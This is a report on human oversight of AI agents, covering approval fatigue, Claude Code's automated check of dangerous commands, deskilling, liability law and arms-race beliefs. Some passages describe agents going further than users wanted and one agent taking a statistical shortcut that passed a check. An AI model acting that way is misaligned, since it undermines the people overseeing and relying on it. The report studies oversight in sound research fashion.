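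Trust was another reason, as 32% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. But Salerno and colleagues warn that people who keep clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and advise software makers not to treat those clicks as evidence that users want the agent to decide for itself.

Many developers who carefully review the code that agents write still approve some agent actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. Developers can return to finished code at any time,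 but to judge a permission request they have to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work.

Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They can't say what caused it, but it suggests that general beliefs about AI have little influence on how people handle repeated requests for approval. Expecting agents to become autonomous soon may therefore not make people check them much less.

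Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two-thirds of their 583 submissions, many because people had answered too fast to be credible. Moreover, approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be sensible.

In the survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. Developers' expectations could account for some of the differences between them, but so could their experience or temperament, and the survey doesn't show which.

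### The new default in Claude Code

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team subscribers to approve each action in Claude Code. New sessions start in "auto mode", in which an automated check is meant to block any of the agent's actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Subscribers can still choose a different setting.

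Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change mainly on the grounds that manual approval was working badly. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the prompts turned off, so auto mode adds a check to those sessions. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

Anthropic also tested people directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures imply the following breakdown.

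| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the automated check would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to only 943. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is stronger evidence of fatigue than the surveys because it is based on what people did.

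Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result. It says auto mode lets the agent work alone for longer, and customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have affected them. They might have been more careful with their own files, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

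Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. In sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic looked for seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. It found them in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

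Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the automated check missed 17%. According to the post, auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully examines every action. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but it still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

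In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps, for the same kinds of subscriber. The test results it published cover only Claude Code. Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but someone who asks an agent to answer email or update a budget often has no such test. Anthropic had pointed out in February that oversight may change more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

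### Were people bound to fail?

The case for the new default is strong if the alternative is the old prompts, because auto mode misses 11% of dangerous commands and the prompts miss 86%. The benefit would disappear only if auto mode led people to use agents so much more that the number of dangerous commands rose about eightfold.

But Anthropic compared its automated check with the existing prompts, not with better ones. The existing prompts interrupted people dozens or hundreds of times a day, often over something harmless. Studies of browser warnings and phone permissions had long shown that people pay less attention to such messages the more they see. It was therefore predictable that many users would fail to check carefully, though there is no evidence that Anthropic wanted them to.

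The rejected plans suggest that people can check agents more carefully. A plan describes the whole approach to a task while the user can still easily change it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because users may reject a plan simply to get an approach they prefer, and approving 97% of commands may be about right if nearly all are harmless. Still, it shows that the same people don't approve everything an agent proposes.

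In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh explain what the prompts lacked. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks, and concluded that effective oversight requires four conditions.

- **Knowledge.** Users understand what the agent can do and how it is likely to fail.
- **Observation.** They can see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
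- **Control.** They can limit its tools and data, and rule out certain actions.
- **Intervention.** They can pause, correct or undo its work before errors compound.

According to Passi and Singh, developers concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Users then risk taking the blame for a system they could hardly control, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls becoming a "moral crumple zone".

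One of the laboratory's tests shows why it matters to observe an agent's steps. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed, and the researchers found the error only when they examined the agent's steps. With different flies, the same method could easily have given a wrong answer.

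Reading everything an agent does isn't practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

A better approach is to show people the few things that would reveal a mistake. When an agent analysed how flies walk, the laboratory's lead researcher looked at a graph of the left and right front legs' movements. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. This takes seconds to check, but it misses some errors, such as when agents shifted all their results by one video frame and the graph still looked plausible.

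These cases show what good oversight involves, but not how often it would work under ordinary conditions. The laboratory's purpose was to test agents, so its researchers had time to investigate an answer that looked right, while a developer with a deadline usually doesn't have that time.

The old prompts were therefore weak oversight, largely because of their design, and deserved to be replaced. A fairer test would compare the automated check alone with one that also refers a few serious cases to a person and explains what could go wrong. The 6 extra commands that the testers caught provide little evidence of how well the second version would work, because those testers had to spot a rare danger among many routine requests.

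Approval fatigue was reason enough to change the prompts, but expectations about autonomy may have influenced which remedy Anthropic chose. Anthropic also argues that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. A company that expected agents to remain closely supervised would have had more reason to improve the prompts instead of removing them.

### Does unused skill fade?

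People who check less may also become worse at checking. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching its remaining failures. Passi and Singh also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in one randomised trial, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

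In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well Polish doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after getting used to it. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be small or very large.

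Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that this was the first real-world study to suggest that AI might be reducing doctors' skill in colonoscopy. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against blaming AI alone. The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them, such as the doctors' workload, could have affected the result. Sánchez adds that the periods were short and all the clinics were in one country.

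A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
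| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than before. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start and five found them more often, which is roughly what chance would produce. But some of the less experienced doctors performed only a few colonoscopies in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

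Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. It may also have more to do with attention than with skill. They cite an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when the software was on, and doctors might keep that habit when the software is off.

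This would help a company that wants to restore human review, because its staff might recover their skills quickly. But doctors who use this software still perform the whole examination themselves, whereas a claims reviewer who only approves an agent's decisions may stop assessing claims, perhaps for years. Neither study tested such a long break, or what happens to beginners who never learn to work without AI.

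### Do people think checking is pointless?

There is little direct evidence that people check less because they expect human oversight to disappear. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The belief that review can't keep up is close to a belief that checking is pointless, but it concerns developers' present workload, and it may well be true.

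Most people don't seem to want oversight to end. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about tasks ranging from booking travel to managing their health. Many were happy for AI to do much of the work if a person kept some oversight or the final say. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what an agent could do, a clearer view of its work or a way to undo its mistakes. People who value oversight this much probably stop checking because it is slow and tiring, not because they think it is no longer needed.

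Expectations could still affect people through their colleagues. Developers who approved code they didn't understand were slightly more likely to feel pressure to keep up with others. Someone who believes everyone else has stopped checking may stop too, for fear of looking slow. Expectations can also make people more careful. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees became more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents.

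To measure the effect, researchers could give developers the same agent and tell a random half that the next version will stop asking for approval, and the other half that agents will keep asking for years. They could then slip in harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic did. If the developers who expected approval to end caught fewer of them, the expectation would be the cause.

The effect may be larger among managers, who decide whether to fund oversight. Suppose the insurer could buy software that shows reviewers why the agent rejected a claim. The purchase is easy to justify if the insurer expects to need reviewers for another ten years. But if it expects the agent to work alone by next year, it will probably keep the old approval screen, which shows reviewers only a decision and a button. They will then catch few mistakes and get little practice at finding them. A year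 later, the insurer will find that the reviewers hardly ever correct the agent, and it can use that as a reason to let them go.

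## Does liability law encourage or restrain delegation?

Before an insurer lays off its last claims reviewers, its lawyers will want to know who pays if the AI agent gets a claim badly wrong. If the company can avoid paying by blaming the software, or an employee who had no real chance of catching the mistake, delegating costs it little. If the company always has to pay, it has a reason to delegate only what it trusts the agent to do.

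Suppose that dropping human review of a batch of claims saves the insurer $100 but creates a 1% chance of a $20,000 mistake that a reviewer would have caught. The expected loss is $200, but the insurer will care only about the share it bears.

| Insurer's share of the loss | Its expected cost | Its net result from dropping review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | Loses $100 |
| 50% | $100 | Breaks even |
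| 10% | $20 | Gains $80 |

Dropping review is wasteful in every row, because it saves $100 and causes $200 of harm on average. In the last row, the insurer still drops review because other people bear $180 of the harm.

Even under full liability, the strictest rule, overconfidence can lead to too much delegation, because liability restrains a company only if the company thinks mistakes are likely. If the managers believe the chance of a mistake is 0.3% when it is really 1%, they will expect to pay $60 and will drop review. The advantage of full liability is that the managers will receive more bills than they expected and can learn from them.

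But a company pays only if the victims claim. If one victim in ten claims, a company that is legally responsible for the whole loss will pay a tenth of it on average, which puts it in the last row of the table.

### The nearest human

A company can bear less of the loss if somebody else takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens to people who work with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the person operating it.

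Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times*, in a front-page headline, attributed it mainly to human error.

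In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and two fairly inexperienced pilots had to take manual control of an aircraft that normally flew itself. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning then misled them, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and sounded again each time a pilot began to correct the mistake. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

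Aviation rules make this outcome likely. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, while an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so officially only the pilot can have failed. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but objects that pilots kept all of the responsibility after giving up much of the control.

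The same thing happened on the road in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The local police chief said at first that Uber was probably not at fault, and raised the possibility of charging the safety driver. Prosecutors charged the driver but never Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

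People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. It indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish also notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault.

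An insurer that keeps one reviewer, with a few seconds for each claim, can blame the agent's mistakes on the person who approved them, while an insurer with no reviewers has nobody to blame. Where blaming a reviewer reduces what a company pays, the cheapest arrangement may be to keep one who has too little time to check the agent's decisions.

Elish wrote about public blame, which can differ from legal liability. American and British employers generally have to compensate people their employees injure through carelessness at work, so blaming the reviewer would not usually save the insurer from paying a customer. It might still protect the managers' careers and the agent's reputation. Shifting blame saves more money when the person blamed works for another organisation or is a customer, such as the driver of a car.

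### Can a company blame its AI?

A company could also try to blame the AI itself. The best-known attempt was by Air Canada, in a dispute over a small sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. But according to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

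In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. As the decision describes it, this argument would also have excused the airline from liability for its human employees' mistakes. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". People often report that Air Canada itself called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but the decision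 doesn't make clear whether it did.

The decision put Air Canada in the first row of the table, but only because Moffatt persisted for 15 months over a loss of about 650 dollars. Most people would probably have given up. Small mistakes by an agent that handles millions of requests may therefore cost a company very little, even where the law entirely favors the customers.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the bill was meant to ensure that a legal entity answers for such harm. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and its only example of one who had tried was Air Canada. The bill therefore changed the law very little, though it may discourage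 companies from counting on a court to accept the defence one day.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, addresses this by allowing evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The statute stops a company from avoiding liability by blaming the machine, but the company can still blame the people around it, which leaves the moral crumple zone in place. For example, a software maker could argue that a hospital's doctor should have noticed the error, and a carmaker could say the same of a driver.

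In a February 2017 resolution on robots and civil law, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several liability options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they caused. No robot of the time could have made use of that status, so the option rested on an expectation of future autonomy.

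The following year, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics argued in an open letter that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, whom the California committee quotes, similarly warns against ideas that would let those who profit from AI avoid liability for its harms.

This worry is reasonable because an electronic person would own only what somebody had given it. If the insurer in the example set up its agent as a legal person with $2,000 and the agent caused a loss of $20,000, the victim would recover a tenth of the loss and the insurer would be in the last row of the table. A law could prevent this by requiring the agent to hold enough money or insurance to cover the full loss, but then the insurer would bear the cost as before and the new legal person would add little. The Parliament itself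 concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Who pays in Europe?

The European Union now relies mainly on manufacturers' liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to compensate anyone injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely.

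A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presented it. A company that advertises an agent as able to work unsupervised therefore raises the standard the agent must meet. This gives companies a reason to describe their products more modestly, at least where a mistake could injure someone.

The directive has less effect on the insurer. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, such as the loss when an agent wrongly rejects a claim. It also applies mostly to the agent's maker, not to the company that decided to stop reviewing the agent's decisions.

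The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have dealt more directly with companies that use AI carelessly. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still sue under national law, but they will often have to prove how an agent they have never seen went wrong. The harder this is to prove, the less of the loss the company can expect to pay.

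The EU's AI Act instead requires oversight before anything goes wrong. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority matters most for the moral crumple zone, because it rules out a supervisor with no power to intervene.

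These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A company that would have had to keep competent supervisors this year can now do without them for at least 16 more months, though it may struggle to rehire them when the duties begin. But a company that expects the new dates to hold has a reason to keep its supervisors, and the duties would then restrain delegation before they applied.

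### When the state declares that a car drives itself

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out when a person may legally stop supervising a vehicle. The government can authorise a vehicle that passes a *self-driving test*, which requires that the maker intended it to travel autonomously and that it can do so safely and legally. The government applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car could pass on a dry motorway and fail in a snowy city.

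A vehicle travels "autonomously" under the Act if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Under an earlier law of 2018, whose wording appears in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a vehicle drives itself if it "does not *need* to be monitored" (emphasis added). The new definition depends on what people do rather than on what the car can do, so a car that could manage alone is not travelling autonomously under the 2024 Act while someone in it watches the road, ready to take over. In the terms used for AI agents, the Act defines autonomy as delegated autonomy and covers capability through a separate test of whether the car is safe.

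Authorisation changes who is responsible. Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company of good repute and sound finances with general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the test. If the vehicle has no driver at all, the government can also require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the journey.

Once the system is driving, anyone in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge*. The UK Parliament gave users-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, like speeding or running a red light. They are still responsible for other things, such as being fit and qualified to drive, and they lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car to use the system where it isn't authorised.

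The immunity also ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user doesn't do so in the time allowed. The pilots of Flight 447 couldn't cope with the same kind of handover. The Act is meant to make it fairer than the aviation rules do. The government must set requirements designed to ensure that users can notice the request and have enough time to prepare, and that the car deals safely with a user who doesn't respond. If the car breaches that last requirement and this leads to an offence, the user keeps the immunity.

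From 7 January 2027, the Act also bars companies from using eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", to market a vehicle to British users unless the state has recognised it as self-driving. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that companies may still use these words for a single feature, as in "autonomous emergency braking". A separate offence covers any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself. This could include a misleading name like Autopilot, which is not among the eight terms. Either offence carries up to two years in prison.

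When an official authorises a car as self-driving, the state's declaration makes itself true in one respect, because the car's user stops being answerable for how it drives. Like Austin's example of saying "I do" at a wedding, the authorisation is itself the change in legal status rather than the cause of it. Users keep this immunity even after the government withdraws the authorisation, if they could not reasonably have known about the withdrawal. For the offence of confusing marketing, the UK Parliament also requires courts to assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot safely drive itself, however well it actually drives.

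However, a legal declaration cannot make a car brake in time. The Act requires the government to assess a car before authorising it. The government can then suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic offence or no longer passes the test. To that extent, the law recognises a capability that already exists.

Authorisation also affects how drivers behave. A driver who is immune from prosecution for the car's mistakes has much less reason to watch the road than one who would be prosecuted for them. Two identical cars could therefore receive different amounts of human supervision because the state had authorised only one of them. This difference passes the counterfactual test for delegated autonomy, but its cause is a legal decision. It would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense only if officials wrongly believed that the car was safe enough, and even then their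 belief would bring about only the lack of supervision, not the safety.

Expectations can still influence where the state sets the standard. The Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport proposes to set the standard at this minimum, partly because it thinks a stricter one would probably delay self-driving cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. It cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, but accepts that this evidence comes from a single company in another country.

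The department's reasoning is sensible if the cars are as safe as it expects, because delaying them would then lead to more deaths. But it means that a forecast about self-driving cars partly determines how good a car must be before people may stop watching it.

The Act has not yet produced the outcome it anticipates. In May 2026 the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still listed no vehicles. The government cannot authorise any under the new Act until the safety principles take effect, and it plans to implement the Act in 2027. Companies have been able to apply for permits for driverless passenger services since May 2026, but permission to delegate evidently doesn't make a company do so at once. London's first robotaxi service, which Wayve runs with Uber, did not use the permit route. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still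 has a driver in the seat* that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, so the law requires a human in them.

### A jury divides the blame

The most important recent American case concerns a car that did need supervision. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

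In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided that Tesla shared responsibility for the crash with McGee, who would have been the only one to blame on the usual account of such crashes. The jury found that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. It put Tesla's share of the fault at 33%, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site. Tesla has to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter.

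The punitive damages would change the company's decision in the illustrative example. If $43 million is 33% of the harm, the whole harm was about $130 million. A company that expected to pay only a third of any loss would drop review, because it would save $100 and its expected cost would be $66. With the punitive damages, Tesla would pay nearly twice the whole harm. At that rate, the company's expected cost would be over $370, so it would keep its reviewers. A payment above the full harm isn't necessarily excessive as a deterrent, since many victims never sue.

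Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict partly because, it argued, references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). If the verdict stands, carmakers will have to consider that bold claims about a system can persuade customers to stop paying attention and later help those customers' victims in court.

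The verdict may not stand, as Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn it, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla would then owe about $170 million in total, still more than the whole harm. The attorneys general argue that excessive awards discourage innovation that benefits society. Here too, they are using an expectation about a technology's benefits as a reason to reduce the cost of delegating to it.

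The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a different argument, that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If courts accepted this, each company's liability would depend on what the others did, and a safeguard that every company had would be a legal duty only until most of them abandoned it. In the model of firms that watch one another, this would strengthen the links between firms and widen the range in which a shared belief decides whether they delegate. An insurer that was the only one to drop review would look careless in court, but if the whole industry dropped it, the insurer could say that it had followed normal practice.

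### What insurers exclude

Companies usually insure themselves against such claims, which weakens the effect of liability. If the insurer in the example has its own cover and pays only the first $2,000 of any loss, the last row of the table applies to it again, unless the premium it pays rises when it drops review.

Some of this cover is now disappearing. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, in policies that protect directors and professional firms. Insurers can choose whether to adopt such wording, so these exclusions don't show how many companies have lost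 cover.

An exclusion should restrain delegation, because it makes the company that delegates bear the whole loss. It has less effect on companies with few assets. A start-up with $5,000 can pay at most $5,000 of a $20,000 loss, so its expected cost is at most $50, and it gains by dropping review.

Exclusions could also perpetuate themselves. Insurers set prices from past claims, and they have few for AI agents. If they refuse cover because they expect large, unpredictable losses, cautious companies will keep their human reviewers, and insurers will not learn how often unsupervised agents fail. The belief that agents are too risky to insure could then last longer than the evidence would justify, and this self-fulfilling expectation would limit autonomy.

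### Has anyone measured the effect?

No study appears to measure how much liability changes what companies delegate to AI. The California committee states that the risk of liability makes companies test their products and take more care, as economic reasoning would predict, but it offers no measurements. The closest evidence is indirect. Designers and developers told interviewers that they held back from using AI when they could not establish who would be accountable. American radiology software still mostly assists doctors, partly because insurers hesitate to cover software that works alone. Neither finding separates liability from other reasons for caution, such as professional pride or doubts about the software.

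The insurance exclusions would be a better test of how liability affects delegation than California's new law, which abolished a defence that had never succeeded. Many policies run for a year and renew on different dates, so similar companies will lose their cover for AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to their expectations. Researchers could count how many of its agents' decisions each company leaves unreviewed before and after its renewal. If companies restored human review soon after losing cover, while those still waiting to renew did not, liability would be the most likely cause. Researchers could also ask managers beforehand how reliable they expected agents to become, and see whether the most confident managers kept delegating even when their companies had to bear the whole loss.

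## Do beliefs about a race speed delegation, and can warnings slow it?

An army that hands decisions to AI agents seldom has to satisfy an insurer or a court, but it does have to consider what other armies might do. If commanders believe a rival will soon let machines decide faster than people can, they have a reason to do the same, even if they don't trust the machines. Such a belief can be wrong and still have lasting effects, as happened twice with nuclear weapons.

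### The German bomb and the missile gap

After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, physicists who had fled to the United States feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), this fear was the main motive of most scientists who pressed for an American bomb, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi.

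They were wrong about Germany. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, after his armaments chief and physicists estimated that it would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The American project continued at full speed and took up 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew. But the mistake helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb much sooner, because Soviet spies stole the project's secrets. The supposed race also made people accept more danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the first nuclear test, which went ahead despite a small estimated risk of igniting the atmosphere.

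Fear of a German bomb was necessary to start the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after that fear was gone. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned this. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

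In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles that could reach the United States than America had to strike back, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". A secret American estimate of 1961 put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. The army and navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined them and kept the real figures secret for years.

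The United States meanwhile built missiles as fast as it could, and the Soviet Union followed. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, acknowledged that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. When the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had the lead that Americans had wrongly feared earlier, with 1,618 land-based long-range missiles, including those under construction, compared with 1,054 for the United States.

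The false belief was only one cause. The Soviet Union had other reasons to build missiles, such as its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States had begun its own programme before anyone worried about a gap. Without it, both countries would still have built such missiles, but probably later and in smaller numbers.

### How a false belief can start a real race

Suppose two countries are each deciding whether people must review what their military AI agents do. The invented figures below show how much the first country values each outcome, and the second country's values mirror them.

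| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps review | 10 | 0 |
| Country drops review | 8 | 4 |

Each country does best by copying the other. If *p* is the chance that the rival will drop review, keeping review is worth 10 − 10*p* on average and dropping it is worth 8 − 4*p*. Dropping it is therefore better when *p* is above one-third.

Now suppose that neither country wants to drop review, but the first country's intelligence service estimates a 50% chance that the second will. The first country drops review. The second sees this and follows, because it would rather have 4 than 0. Both are worse off than before, and the intelligence service seems to have been right.

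If being the only country to drop review were worth 12 instead of 8, each country would drop it whatever it believed about the other. The race would then start even if neither country was mistaken about the other, and better intelligence would not prevent it. So it matters both whether a rival is really racing and how much people think the winner would gain.

### Is China racing?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. They warned that a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

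Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He sees the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as mainly between American companies.

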